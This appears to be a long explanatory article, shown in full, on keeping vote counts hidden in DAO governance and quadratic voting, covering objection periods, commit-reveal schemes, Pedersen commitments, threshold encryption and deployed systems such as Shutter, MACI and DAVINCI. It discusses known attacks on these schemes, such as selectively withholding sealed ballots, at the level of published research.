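The extension protects only a proposal's opponents. A late vote against a winning proposal triggers no extension, so the proposal's supporters get no time to respond. Opponents who vote in the extra period can also see exactly how many votes they need, with no risk that supporters will respond. Under quadratic voting, they could buy just enough votes to defeat the proposal.

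Lido's developers considered several rules before proposing the current one. Potapkin, Kozin and colleagues (2022) worried in *ADR #5* that an attacker could collect 5 per cent of all Lido's tokens, enough to pass a proposal that few others had voted on. The attacker could vote in the last block of transactions before the deadline and carry out the proposal in the next one. Members who suspected an attack would have to vote against the proposal with all their tokens, because they could not know how many the attacker was holding back.

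Potapkin and colleagues decided against raising the minimum support for a proposal, because this would make ordinary decisions harder too. They also considered reducing the weight of late votes, but an attacker could respond by voting earlier, and honest members who reacted to the attack would then have less weight than the attacker. Giving a small committee a veto would concentrate power. They chose to end every vote with a period for objections only, and acknowledged that favouring the opposition made deadlock more likely.

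All these rules depend on people watching the vote and responding in time. The Nouns rule cannot work with a hidden count, because the contract has to detect when a losing proposal starts winning. OpenZeppelin's extension has the same problem if only votes in favour count towards the quorum. Lido's objection period starts at a fixed time, so a DAO could encrypt the main vote and publish the count before objections begin, deliberately letting objectors vote after seeing it.

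In May 2026, Nouns members voted on *Secret Ballot Voting & Sealed Bid Auctions for Nouns DAO* (2026), which received no votes in favour, 150 against and 12 abstentions. The proposal combined secret ballots with sealed-bid auctions and a transfer of funds, so the result does not show how many members objected to secret ballots.

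## Can voters commit first and reveal later?

Voters can hide the running tally without trusting an operator if they all publish sealed ballots and open them only after the deadline. This method, called commit-reveal, works well while people are choosing their votes. Once they start opening ballots, though, the count appears gradually, and anyone who has not yet opened a ballot can decide not to. Under quadratic voting, that choice can restore most of the advantage of voting late unless the rules hold voters to everything they sealed.

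### Sealing a ballot

Suppose the thirty households vote on the playground by QV, and each may cast up to ten votes for or against it. One household wants to cast five votes against, which it writes as −5. It then takes four steps:

1. It picks a long random number, which programmers call a salt, and keeps it secret.
2. It puts −5 and the salt through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short string of characters, and posts the string on the noticeboard.
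3. It waits for the deadline, by which time every household that wants to vote has posted a string of its own.
4. It posts −5 and the salt. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches the string on the board.

The string is a commitment. It must be hiding, which means that it reveals nothing about the vote until the voter opens it, and binding, which means that the voter cannot open it as a different vote. To cheat, the household would need a second salt that gave the same string when combined with another vote. Designers of hash functions try to make two inputs that give the same string practically impossible to find, as George explains in *Learning and Improvement in Kleros Mechanism Design*, an article about an online court that uses this method.

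The salt keeps the commitment from revealing the ballot. A voter with 100 credits and one issue has only 21 possible ballots, from −10 to +10, so without a salt a curious neighbour could hash all 21 and see which result matched the commitment. Adding issues doesn't help much. Two issues allow 317 possible ballots and five allow about half a million, which an ordinary computer can hash in a second or so. With a random 77-digit salt, the neighbour would have to try every salt with every ballot, which no computer could do.

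If the commitment is a plain hash, one voter can copy another's vote. Mallory can post the same hash as Alice, wait for her to reveal her vote and salt, and then reveal the same ones. OpenZeppelin (2020) audited UMA, a system whose token holders settle disputes over bets, and found that voters could copy hidden votes this way. Including the voter's identity in the hash prevents this, much as it would for Helios ballots.

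### Commitments that add up

A Pedersen commitment replaces the hash with algebra. The organisers publish two numbers, g and h, from a group, which is a set of numbers where multiplying any two members gives another member. To commit to m votes, a voter picks a random number r and publishes

C = gᵐ × hʳ

A small example shows why this hides the vote. Suppose g is 2, h is 3, and we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Three votes with r = 4 give 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves 4. Five votes with r = 1 give 2⁵ × 3 = 96, which also leaves 4. For every number of votes from 0 to 10, exactly one r from 0 to 10 gives 4, so a neighbour who sees a 4 on the board learns nothing about the number of votes.

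The toy version is not binding, because a voter can find a second opening by trial and error. Anyone who knows two openings, m with r and n with s, can also work out which power of g equals h:

h = g^((m − n)/(s − r))

Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows how to find this power, and without it nobody can find a second opening. The organisers must also choose h without learning the power themselves, or they could open their own commitments however they liked.

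Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, and the sum of their random numbers opens it. A voting contract can therefore keep a hidden total without access to the individual votes.

### An early election protocol

Fujioka, Okamoto and Ohta designed an election protocol based on commitments in 1992. They wanted nobody to learn even an intermediate result, so that counting could not affect voting. Kremer and Ryan (2005) describe how the protocol works in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting Protocol in the Applied Pi Calculus*.

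The voter seals a vote in a commitment and disguises the commitment with another random number. An administrator checks that the voter is eligible and has not voted before, then signs the disguised commitment without seeing the original. The voter removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original commitment, and sends the signed commitment through an anonymous channel to a collector. After the deadline, the collector publishes the full list of commitments. Voters check that theirs are on it and anonymously send the random numbers that open them.

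The disguise protects ballot privacy, since the administrator knows who voted but cannot match voters to commitments on the list. The two phases protect the running tally. Kremer and Ryan used ProVerif, a program that checks protocols automatically, to prove that an attacker cannot learn a vote before the opening phase, even by guessing votes and testing the guesses. The proof covers only the time before that phase, assumes perfect cryptography, and does not cover voters who tell people how they voted.

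People saw early on that two phases were inconvenient. Cranor and Cytron based their polling system, Sensus, on this protocol but let people vote in a single session, which *Design and Implementation of a Practical Security-Conscious Electronic Polling System* points out as an advantage. As soon as the voter's software gets a receipt for the sealed ballot, it sends the key, and the server that counts the votes opens the ballot and adds it to the tally. Whoever runs that server can therefore watch the count while voting is still going on.

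*Novel Blockchain-based Protocols for Electronic Voting and Auctions* (2025) keeps the commit and reveal phases but makes them easier. Voters post their messages anonymously on a public notice board, and anyone may submit them to the blockchain. The contract pays a reward to whoever delivers an opening. It cancels the vote if it receives more commitments than there are voters, because that proves the administrator signed extra ballots. The voters then share the administrator's deposit.

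### Choosing what to open

Suppose the courtyard uses commit-reveal for its original vote, with three options and one vote per household. One household likes the playground best but expects a close race between the shed and the garden, so it seals a vote for the garden. The other 29 households open their ballots first, leaving the playground and the garden tied at 12 votes each. If the last household opens its ballot, the garden wins. If it says it has lost its salt, its ballot stays sealed and the tie is settled by a draw, which gives the playground an even chance.

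This household has less freedom than a late voter, who could have voted for the playground and made it win. It can only reveal the vote it sealed or withhold it, and in a majority vote between two options, that choice gives it no advantage.

Under QV, keeping a ballot sealed can also save money or credits. If households pay for their votes only when they open them, the household with $100 at stake against the playground can seal nine votes instead of the five it would otherwise buy. If the playground turns out to lead by 8, the household opens its votes, pays $81 and wins. If the lead is 12, the household leaves them sealed and pays nothing.

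Credits allow a more powerful version when voters commit to each issue separately and the contract checks the budget only on opening. A voter with 100 credits can then seal ten votes on every issue, but has enough credits to open only one of these ballots. One example is the earlier voter who was 5 votes behind on issue A, 7 on B and 9 on C, and who valued the three issues at 5, 6 and 10.

| What the voter does | Issues won | Value to the voter |
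|---|---|---|
| Splits the credits in proportion to value and opens everything | None | 0 |
| Seals ten votes on each issue and opens only C | C | 10 |
| Sees the count before choosing any votes | A and B | 11 |

Selective opening gives the voter 10 of the 11 points that seeing the full count would bring. If the rules also allow several sealed ballots of different sizes on the same issue, the voter can gain all 11 by sealing a six-vote ballot on A and an eight-vote ballot on B alongside the ten-vote ballots, then opening whichever pair suits the count.

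Auctions have the same weakness. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. *Riggs* (Tyagi, Arun and colleagues, 2023) describes how a seller can secretly place sealed bids at many prices, wait for the honest bidders to open theirs, and then open only the fake bid just below the winner's. The winner then pays nearly their full bid.

Voters who plan to open their commitments selectively all want to open last. If enough of them wait, the reveal phase becomes the kind of public vote that the commitments were meant to replace, with most ballots appearing in the final minutes.

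### Holding voters to their ballots

*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026), which considers commit-reveal for the blockchain Cardano, points out that such a system needs an explicit rule for votes that are never revealed. No rule can count such a vote as cast, because only the voter knows what it was. The organisers can treat it as an abstention or assign it a default, but the voter can still choose between that and the sealed vote by deciding whether to reveal.

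A simple fix for QV is to require one commitment for the whole ballot. The voter then has to open every issue or none, and the contract rejects any ballot that uses more than 100 credits, so the voter in the table can no longer seal ten votes three times. When each issue is a separate yes-or-no question, voters who backed the sides they prefer have no reason to keep their ballots sealed, because the credits are worthless afterwards and every vote can only help. When projects compete for the same money, voters still have a reason to keep their ballots sealed, because votes for a second choice may turn out to hurt their first choice.

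Some systems need separate commitments, for instance because issues open and close at different times. They can instead require voters to prove in zero knowledge, when they commit, that all their sealed votes together fit the budget. Tyagi and colleagues designed a similar scheme for people who bid in several auctions at once. The contract holds each bidder's money and a Pedersen commitment to the sum of their current bids. With each new bid, the bidder proves that the bid is not negative and that the new sum does not exceed the money held. For a QV budget, the proof has to cover the sum of the squared votes.

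Without such a proof, even a rule that forces voters to open everything would fail. The voter could open the ten votes on C first, which would use up all 100 credits and make the ballots on A and B invalid. Tyagi and colleagues found the equivalent trick in auctions, where a bidder who regrets a bid can quickly buy something from themselves in another auction. The contract cancels the first bid if too little money is left to cover it.

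The organisers can also take a deposit from everyone who commits and keep it if they do not open their vote. The deposit must be larger than what the voter could gain by staying silent. If the household that sealed a vote for the garden values the playground at $40 more than the garden, staying silent is worth $20 to it on average, so a $10 deposit would not be enough. When voters buy votes with money, the organisers could collect $100 from each household, the price of the ten votes it is allowed, and refund the unused part on opening, so that staying silent would never save a household money. When voters use credits, the deposit must be something that still has value after the vote.

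The deposit should be the same for everyone. In an auction, it must be at least as large as the bid, so a public deposit reveals the most a person could have bid. Tyagi and colleagues note that, to hide their bids, bidders have to lock up far more than they mean to spend. In a vote with a fixed maximum, a uniform deposit reveals nothing, though a $100 deposit might discourage a household that only wanted to cast one vote.

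Deposits also punish people who lose their salt or internet connection, and they are hard to combine with anonymity. In the protocol of Fujioka, Okamoto and Ohta, nobody can tell whose commitment is still sealed, so the organisers would not know whom to fine.

Riggs lets other people open the commitments that bidders leave unopened. Each bid contains a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve with a long computation. Once bidding closes, bidders have a set period to open their own bids, which takes almost no work. Anyone may then force open the rest, and the contract pays them from a reward that each bidder put up in advance. The contract announces no result until every commitment has been dealt with. A bidder can still post a commitment that contains nonsense, but it is invalid from the start, so the bidder cannot wait to see the other bids and then decide whether it should count.

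A voter in such a system would gain nothing by refusing to open their commitment, and an honest voter who lost the salt would still have their vote counted. The computation has to take longer than the voting period, or someone could finish it early and read the ballots. If the reward is too small, nobody will do the work, but if it is too large, people may attack other voters' connections to collect it. When Tyagi and colleagues tested their design, checking one bid on the Ethereum blockchain cost about $134 in fees. They expected this to fall substantially, but at that price the method would suit an expensive auction better than a vote about a courtyard.

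### Commit-reveal in use

UMA has probably provided the largest practical test. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, sends disputed results to UMA's token holders. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) collected 3,323 records of UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54 per cent of them, voters decided it was too early to settle the question.

These voters are not supposed to express preferences. UMA pays those who agree with the final result and fines those who do not, so a visible count would tempt everyone to follow the majority. Voters have 24 hours to commit and another 24 to reveal, and unrevealed votes do not count, according to UMA's *Voting walkthrough*. UMA's design document, *DVM 2.0*, sets the fine for each wrong or missing vote at 0.1 per cent of the voter's staked tokens (those locked up in order to vote).

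UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* correctly argues that the reveal phase prevents anyone from changing an answer after seeing outcomes. Voters can still withhold an answer, though, and the fine does little to stop them. Someone who sees during the reveal phase that their answer is losing will pay 0.1 per cent whether or not they reveal it. If wrong votes cost more than missing ones, voters in the minority would even save money by staying silent. The design-rating system proposed in *3D Marketplace* (2019) penalises missing reveals partly for this reason.

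Neither UMA nor Kleros, the online court, appears to publish how many sealed votes stay sealed. The nearest evidence for UMA is Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard*, a website that tracks its votes. During one commit phase in 2026, it showed that 332 voters had committed 6.4 million votes, with 17 of them holding 94 per cent of that total. The size of each large voter's commitment was visible, although the contents were secret.

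In a snapshot taken during a reveal phase that June, 11.5 million of 19.5 million votes had been opened. Betmoar listed 24 large voters as holding almost all of the other 8 million. The phase was still under way, and the total seems to include staked tokens whose owners never committed, so the unopened share is not a failure rate. But the result can depend heavily on a few people who have yet to open their votes. An answer needs the support of about 65 per cent of all staked tokens, or 12.7 million in this case, so none could have passed at that point even if every opened vote had agreed.

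When no answer reaches the threshold, the question goes to another round, where people can change their votes, as the Polymarket Guide explains. Large holders who dislike the emerging result could keep their votes sealed, force a second round and try to win people over in the meantime. A holder of a million tokens would pay a fine of 1,000 tokens for doing this. Some voters would have a financial motive. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that about one dispute in five involved at least one voter with a financial stake in the answer. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes. This evidence doesn't show that anyone has used the tactic. A researcher could look for it by checking whether large holders leave votes sealed more often when their side is losing.

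A UMA voter who commits to ten votes and misses the reveal phase loses about 1 per cent of their stake. A voting cycle usually contains at least four disputes and sometimes more than ten, according to the Polymarket Guide's *Solo Voting vs. Voting Pools*. UMA originally used the past frequency of votes to set the fine so that someone who never voted would roughly break even after staking rewards. The guide now warns that, with several disputes in every cycle, the fines for missed votes far outweigh the rewards.

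Kleros's software supports commit-reveal, but each court can turn it on or off, and none was using it when Kleros announced the option. George, its research director, explains that jurors have to come back to reveal their votes, and that those who forget are penalised as if they had not voted. He still thinks commit-reveal is probably better than public voting in theory. Without it, Kleros relies on appeals to discourage copying, since a juror who follows a mistaken majority loses money if a later round overturns the decision.

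George also points out that jurors can publish their salts early, which reveals their votes while others are still deciding. Aragon Court, a similar service, punishes this by replacing a leaked vote with the word "leaked", which can never be on the winning side, according to Aragon's *Voting*. A juror can avoid this penalty by proving in zero knowledge how they voted, without revealing the salt. A discussion called *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* describes another method, in which a juror sets up a contract that destroys their own deposit unless they vote as announced. This gives other jurors good reason to believe the announcement without seeing the salt.

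### Keeping other people's ballots sealed

A voter who wants to open a ballot may be unable to. On a blockchain, the opening is a transaction that has to enter the ledger before the deadline. OpenZeppelin warned in its audit of UMA that votes would not count if heavy traffic delayed them for too long. Glaeser and colleagues describe how an attacker could also cause the delay by bribing the block proposers, who choose which transactions enter the ledger next, to leave out certain ballots until voting ends.

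The reveal phase is an attractive time to do this because the attacker can see the count and pick the ballots that matter. Suppose that in the DAO's vote on the software firm, the proposal is 100,000 votes behind in the opened ballots, and the founder has not yet opened a commitment backed by 400,000 tokens. An opponent can defeat the proposal by keeping that one transaction off the ledger. During the commit phase, the opponent would not have known whether blocking the founder was worth a bribe. If the DAO takes deposits, the founder loses the deposit as well as the vote.

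Voters can protect themselves from censorship by opening their ballots early, since the attacker would have to keep paying the proposers of every block until the deadline. Waiting to see how the count develops is therefore riskier, and the voters most exposed to censorship are those who hope to open selectively and those who are just slow. But voters who open early show their ballots to everyone who waits.

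Paying other people to deliver openings doesn't solve the problem, because block proposers can ignore those transactions too. Forced opening works better because, once the commitment is on the ledger, blocking the voter's own opening only delays the result. An attacker would instead have to keep the commitment off the ledger, before anyone knew the count.

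## Can trustees keep the count encrypted until voting closes?

A group of trustees can keep the count encrypted until voting closes if too few of them collude to decrypt it early and enough of them take part in decrypting it at the end. Voters don't have to return to open their ballots, as they do under commit-reveal, so they can't watch the count and then withhold their votes. Quadratic voting also requires the system to check that each encrypted ballot follows the squared-price rule. Cryptographers have solved that problem in several ways, but finding trustees who are both honest and reliable is harder.

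### Adding up encrypted votes

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone add up encrypted votes without decrypting them. The voting systems that use it in practice mostly rely on variants of ElGamal encryption, according to Huber, Küsters and Reisert, in *PQKryvos*. The variant that suits vote counting, exponential ElGamal, works in the same kind of group as a Pedersen commitment. The trustees choose a secret key s and publish g and K = gˢ. To encrypt v votes, a voter picks a random number r and posts two numbers:

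A = gʳ and B = gᵛ × Kʳ

The factor Kʳ hides the vote. Anyone who knows s can calculate Kʳ as Aˢ, since both equal gʳˢ, and then divide B by it to get gᵛ. If v is small, they can find v by trying each possible value.

As with Pedersen commitments, multiplying two encrypted votes, A by A and B by B, gives an encryption of their total. For example, let g be 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, as before. The secret key is 6, so K is 18, the remainder of 2⁶ = 64. Ana casts five votes for a proposal, Ben casts three against it, and Carla casts two for it.

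| | Votes | r | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | −3 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Carla | +2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All three multiplied | +4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Anyone can calculate the A and B in the last row from the three encrypted ballots. The trustees decrypt only that row. They raise its A to the power of the secret key, which gives 3⁶ = 729, or 16 in this group. They then divide B, which is 3, by 16. The result is 16, because 16 × 16 = 256, which equals 3 in this group. Since 16 is 2⁴, the proposal has passed by four votes. The trustees also publish a zero-knowledge proof that they decrypted correctly, so they cannot announce a false total.

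During the vote, anyone can copy the encrypted total from the bulletin board. A person with the secret key could decrypt it every hour without leaving a trace, and could also decrypt each ballot.

### Splitting the key

Threshold encryption splits the secret key among m trustees so that decrypting takes at least t of them, such as any three of five. In the usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height of a curve at zero, and each trustee receives the curve's height at a different nonzero point.

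In the example, the key is 6 and the curve could be 6 + 2x + x². Exponents in this small group repeat every 11 steps, so we keep the remainder after dividing by 11. The five trustees receive 9, 3, 10, 8 and 8. Three points determine a curve of this type, so the first three trustees could recover the key by calculating 3 × 9 − 3 × 3 + 10 = 28, which has remainder 6. Two trustees together learn nothing about the key, because every possible key has a curve that passes through their two points.

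The trustees can decrypt the final total without reassembling the key. Each trustee raises the total's A to the power of their own share and publishes the result. Anyone can combine three of these results to decrypt the total, but the results don't help decrypt anything else.

If one person created the key and then handed out the shares, that person could decrypt the count alone. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes how trustees can create the key together. In the simplest version, each trustee chooses a secret key and publishes the matching public key, and the product of the public keys becomes the election key. A dishonest trustee could wait for the others to publish, choose a secret s, and publish gˢ divided by the product of their keys. The election key would then be gˢ, and the dishonest trustee could decrypt everything alone. To prevent this, each trustee has to prove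 in zero knowledge that they know the secret key matching their public key. The dishonest trustee can't do this, because they know s but not the secret key for the value they published.

Experts have missed this attack. Benaloh and colleagues found that the method in one of the few papers to set out threshold key generation for elections was open to it when most trustees were dishonest. The voting system Belenios cites that paper for its method but requires an additional proof from each trustee, which Benaloh and colleagues showed makes it secure.

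With five trustees and a threshold of three, any three can collude to read the count early, and any three can block the result by being absent. With m trustees and a threshold of t, it takes t trustees to read the count and m − t + 1 to block it, so raising the threshold makes early reading harder but blocking easier.

Trustees who block the result may even see it first. Suppose two of the five have published their contributions after the deadline, and the other three all support the proposal. Any one of the three can privately add their own contribution and learn the result. If the proposal has lost, all three can claim to have lost their keys. The voter who claimed to have lost a salt used the same trick, but here it cancels the whole vote instead of one ballot.

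### Checking the squared price

A voter could encrypt a thousand votes in one ballot, so Helios requires a proof that each encrypted number is 0 or 1. Quadratic voting lets voters cast different numbers of votes, so the system has to check that each voter has paid v² for v votes or has stayed within a budget of credits. Exponential ElGamal lets people add encrypted votes but not multiply them, so nobody can calculate the squares from the encrypted ballots.

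Park and Rivest designed a system in which trustees can keep the count encrypted until voting closes. In their wax version, officials weigh the wax to find the votes and count the cash from a locked box to find the revenue. The cryptographic version replaces the wax with an encryption scheme by Boneh, Goh and Nissim, which allows any number of additions and one multiplication on encrypted values. The multiplication uses a pairing, an operation that takes two elements of one group and produces an element of another, whose exponent is the product of theirs. The second group has no pairing, so nobody can multiply again, but squaring a vote takes only one multiplication.

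| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total the trustees open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted votes | +5 | −3 | +2 | 4 |
| Encrypted squares | 25 | 9 | 4 | 38 |

Anyone can calculate both encrypted totals from the bulletin board, and the trustees decrypt only those two numbers. One total, 4, decides the vote, and the other, 38, is the revenue, which determines the refunds and is used to check the cash. If a single vote costs one cent and the boxes contain less than 38 cents, somebody has mishandled the money. The boxes may contain more if a voter paid and then left without casting the ballot.

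In such a small vote, the two totals reveal a good deal. If people can buy only whole votes, just two sets of three ballots match those totals: +5, −3 and +2, or +6, −1 and −1. Ben knows that he cast −3, so he can tell that the other two cast +5 and +2, but not who cast which. With thousands of voters, a vast number of combinations would match.

Publishing the individual payments would reveal much more, even without names. Park and Rivest give the example of a vote buyer who tells a voter to spend exactly $42.13. Few others are likely to spend that amount, so its absence from the list would suggest that the voter had disobeyed. The list would not show which side the money supported, but the buyer could choose voters who already favor the buyer's side and would otherwise have spent less.

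This would let the buyer get around the quadratic price. At one cent for the first vote, $42.13 buys about 65 votes. Two people spending that much each would cast about 130 votes for $84.26, while one person would pay $168.52 for the same number. Ten people splitting the votes equally would together pay a tenth of what one person would. Keeping the list secret makes checking on strangers harder, but it doesn't stop friends who trust each other from sharing the cost. Park and Rivest leave that problem of cost sharing unsolved.

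The payments must not leak information in other ways either. Park and Rivest's polling stations accept only cash, because banks keep records of card and cheque payments. They also advise against putting cash machines nearby, since withdrawals would hint at how many votes each person bought. For online surveys, they suggest a cryptocurrency that hides the amounts people pay. This works only if many people also use the currency for other purposes. Otherwise, buying it would reveal how much a voter planned to spend. Park and Rivest do not support online voting for government elections.

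In the cash system, the voting machine collects v² before it accepts a ballot, so the voter doesn't have to prove anything. In a credit system, a voter with 100 credits for several issues must prove that the squares of the hidden votes add up to no more than 100, without revealing the sum. But if leftover credits are worthless, there is no revenue to refund, so the trustees don't need to decrypt the 38.

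### A record that stays sealed

Pereira and Rønne, in *End-to-End Verifiable Quadratic Voting with Everlasting Privacy*, identify two drawbacks of Park and Rivest's system. The encryption scheme needs a large number whose prime factors nobody knows, and it is hard for trustees to produce one together. The encrypted votes also stay on the bulletin board, so anyone who breaks the encryption decades later, perhaps with a quantum computer, could read them.

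Their own protocol puts commitments on the board instead. Each voter starts with a public commitment to their budget. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and wants to cast five votes:

1. The voter encrypts 5 and 25 and sends them to the election authority. From these, anyone who receives them can derive commitments to the same two numbers.
2. The voter proves in zero knowledge that the second number is the square of the first, and that the first lies within an allowed range.
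3. The authority posts the commitments and these proofs next to the voter's name, but keeps the encrypted numbers off the board.
4. Anyone can divide the old budget commitment by the commitment to 25, which gives a commitment to the remaining 75 credits. The voter proves that this remainder is not negative.

The number of votes needs its own limit, in addition to the voter's budget, because exponents in these groups wrap round. In the small group above, they repeat every 11 steps, so 25 counts as 3, and a voter could cast five votes for three credits. In a full-sized group, the square of the number of votes wraps round only if that number is enormous, which the range proof rules out.

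After voting ends, the trustees add up the encrypted votes and decrypt the total. They also publish the number that opens the product of all the vote commitments, so anyone can check the result. They do the same for the payments and divide the revenue equally among the voters, who can spend it in the next election.

A Pedersen commitment is consistent with every possible number of votes, so even a computer with unlimited power cannot work out a ballot from the public record alone. This matters more than usual here because credits carry over, so someone who decrypted an old ballot would learn something about how many credits the voter has left. The running tally doesn't need permanent secrecy, because it only has to stay hidden until the vote closes.

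The protocol assumes that voters have a good source of random numbers, that everyone sees the same bulletin board, and that too few trustees collude to reach the threshold. Trustees receive the encrypted votes, so a group large enough to reach the threshold could read them early. If a dishonest authority keeps a copy of those votes, anyone who later obtains the copy and breaks the encryption could read them too. The accuracy of the result is also less well protected than the secrecy of the votes, since anyone who can break the cryptography during the election could open a commitment in two ways and falsify the total.

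Huber and colleagues point out that when a protocol keeps the encrypted votes off the board, trustees could falsely say that a ciphertext was malformed, and the public could not check. Pereira and Rønne address this by requiring the authority to verify each ciphertext before posting the ballot, so nobody can reject it afterwards. The authority could still refuse to post a valid ballot, but the voter would at least see that it was missing.

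Voters can also prove how they voted by opening their own commitments, which would help a vote buyer. Pereira and Rønne leave this problem for future work. Computing power is not an obstacle, since they estimate that preparing a ballot on one question would take 8.4 milliseconds on a laptop processor from 2012, and that finding the total for about a million voters would take around three seconds.

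### Splitting votes among projects

On a blockchain, voters often want to divide their votes among many projects or give them to a delegate who knows more. *Universally Composable On-Chain Quadratic Voting for Liquid Democracy*, from the research arm of Input Output, the company behind the Cardano blockchain, describes a protocol for both. The protocol uses type 2 of Kovalchuk and colleagues' three rules, so each voter divides the square root of their stake. If the stakes are public, anyone can calculate the square roots in advance, so voters only have to show that the hidden parts of their ballot add up to the right one.

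If each project had a separate encrypted vote, a voter could spend their full power on every one. Commit-reveal has the same weakness when voters seal each issue separately. The protocol therefore checks how each voter divides their power across all projects. Its security proof holds when it runs alongside other protocols, as it would on a blockchain, and relies on a standard assumption about the kind of group that ElGamal uses.

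The ballots are large. A delegate's ballot grows with the number of projects, and a voter's grows with the number of both projects and possible delegates. In a test setting with 64 voters, 128 delegates and 128 projects, the traffic came to about 2.7 megabytes per project, or roughly 350 megabytes for all 128. The paper calls this practical, but it is a lot of data for 192 participants to put on a shared ledger.

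Even with delegation, voters must still trust whoever holds the key. *Privacy-Preserving Decision-Making over Blockchain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), an earlier design with delegation, guarantees privacy only while most voting committee members are honest. Designs without a committee also need budget proofs, which both Cicada and *QV-net* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provide.

### Systems in use

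Shutter is the most widely used encrypted voting system among DAOs. Its trustees, called Keypers, create a new public key for each proposal. A voter on Snapshot chooses an option as usual, and their device encrypts the choice before sending it. After the deadline, each Keyper releases a share of the secret key. Once enough shares are available, anyone can assemble the key and decrypt every ballot, and Snapshot tallies the votes.

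Quadratic voting is simpler with Shutter because Shutter does not use homomorphic tallying. Snapshot can check each ballot against the rules after it is opened, so voters don't have to prove that they stayed within their budget. They also don't have a second step that they might skip, because the Keypers' key opens all the ballots together. Kleros, the online court, was testing Shutter in late 2025.

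This simple design makes the ballots public after the deadline, so a vote buyer can check them then. Shutter's developers plan a permanent version that adds up the encrypted votes and decrypts only the totals, but PSE's survey lists it as a research prototype.

According to PSE, more than 850 DAOs have used Shutter on Snapshot since 2022, for over 5,500 proposals and 350,000 votes, or about 64 votes per proposal. Encrypted votes are still rare on Snapshot, given the 51 million votes in Balietti and colleagues' data. PSE also says that nobody has reported a privacy failure in about three years. This is weak evidence that votes stayed private, because Keypers could secretly collude to read the count early, and Shutter's team helped write the survey.

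MACI, which PSE develops, has a single coordinator instead of a group of trustees. Voters post their ballots on a blockchain, encrypted so that only they and the coordinator can read them. The coordinator decrypts the ballots, adds them up, and publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct. MACI supports quadratic voting, in which five votes use 25 credits, and the proof covers the counting rules as well as the sum.

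The coordinator cannot falsify the result but can read every vote as it arrives, so they always know the running tally. They can also refuse to publish a result they dislike, and they cannot publish any result if they lose the key. However, MACI makes it difficult to sell votes. Voters can secretly change their voting key and cast a new ballot, so a buyer never knows whether the ballot they paid for still counts. Organisers have used MACI in several funding rounds, including some run by Gitcoin, but PSE does not give the total number of votes.

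*DAVINCI*, by Escrich, Bellés-Muñoz and colleagues, combines homomorphic tallying with a group of trustees called sequencers. The sequencers jointly create an ElGamal key and keep an encrypted running total. Each voter proves in zero knowledge that the ballot follows the rules. A ballot is a list of numbers with adjustable limits, so the same proof system can handle quadratic, ranked and approval voting. If someone votes again, the sequencers subtract the old encrypted ballot from the total and add the new one. They also change the randomness in stored ballots, so an observer cannot tell a replacement from a routine update.

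| System | Who could read the count early | Who could block the result | What becomes public at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter on Snapshot | Enough Keypers to reach the threshold | Enough absent Keypers | Every ballot, with the voter's identity |
| MACI | The coordinator | The coordinator | Totals |
| DAVINCI | Enough sequencers to reach the threshold | Enough absent sequencers | Totals |

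DAVINCI's design appears to offer the best combination of properties, but it is the least tried in practice. When PSE assessed it, the system was running only on a test network and still lacked joint key generation. In March 2026, Escrich and colleagues described it as ready for deployment in the short term, with every component tested as a proof of concept.

DAVINCI may also be cheaper to run than MACI. Ethereum measures the work a transaction requires in units called gas. PSE estimates that DAVINCI uses about 350,000 gas for a batch of 60 votes, or 5,800 per vote. MACI uses about 2.8 million for a batch of 89 messages, or 31,000 per message. The DAVINCI figure is more tentative because the system was not yet in regular use.

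### When trustees fail

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its own election because a trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his decryption key. The association had used Helios for the month-long vote to fill seven positions, heise online's *WTF* reports. Its bylaws called for three independent trustees, and all three had to take part in the decryption so that no two could collude to read the votes. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes a statement in which the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake."

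For the new election, the association decided to let any two of the three trustees decrypt the result and to give them clearer written instructions, Turner reported on the news site Digit. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple way to get the same threshold in a system like Helios, which normally needs every key. Three trustees sit round a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees together then hold all three keys.

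To estimate what the association gained and gave up, suppose each trustee, independently of the others, has a 5 per cent chance of losing their key and a separate 5 per cent chance of being willing to leak the count.

| Trustees needed to decrypt | Chance that the result is lost | Chance that enough would leak the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
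| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three keys gives excellent secrecy but makes losing the result almost three times as likely as with a single trustee. Requiring two of three keys is a better balance, and requiring three of five improves secrecy further while also reducing the risk of losing the result.

These figures depend on the trustees being independent, and Benaloh and colleagues argue that in practice they rarely are. Organisers often choose trustees from the local community who lack the expertise to check their own work, so they just follow instructions. Even expert trustees usually run software from a single source. If that software secretly copies their keys, five trustees offer no more protection than one. Benaloh and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that can prove which program it is running, so that outsiders can check the program instead of relying on the trustees.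 That would help against bad software, but voters would then have to trust the hardware's makers.

Some organisations accept the risk of a single key. Estonia has long kept the key for its internet elections in one tamper-resistant device, according to Benaloh and colleagues. A backup preserves the key if the device fails, but it also gives a thief another copy to steal.

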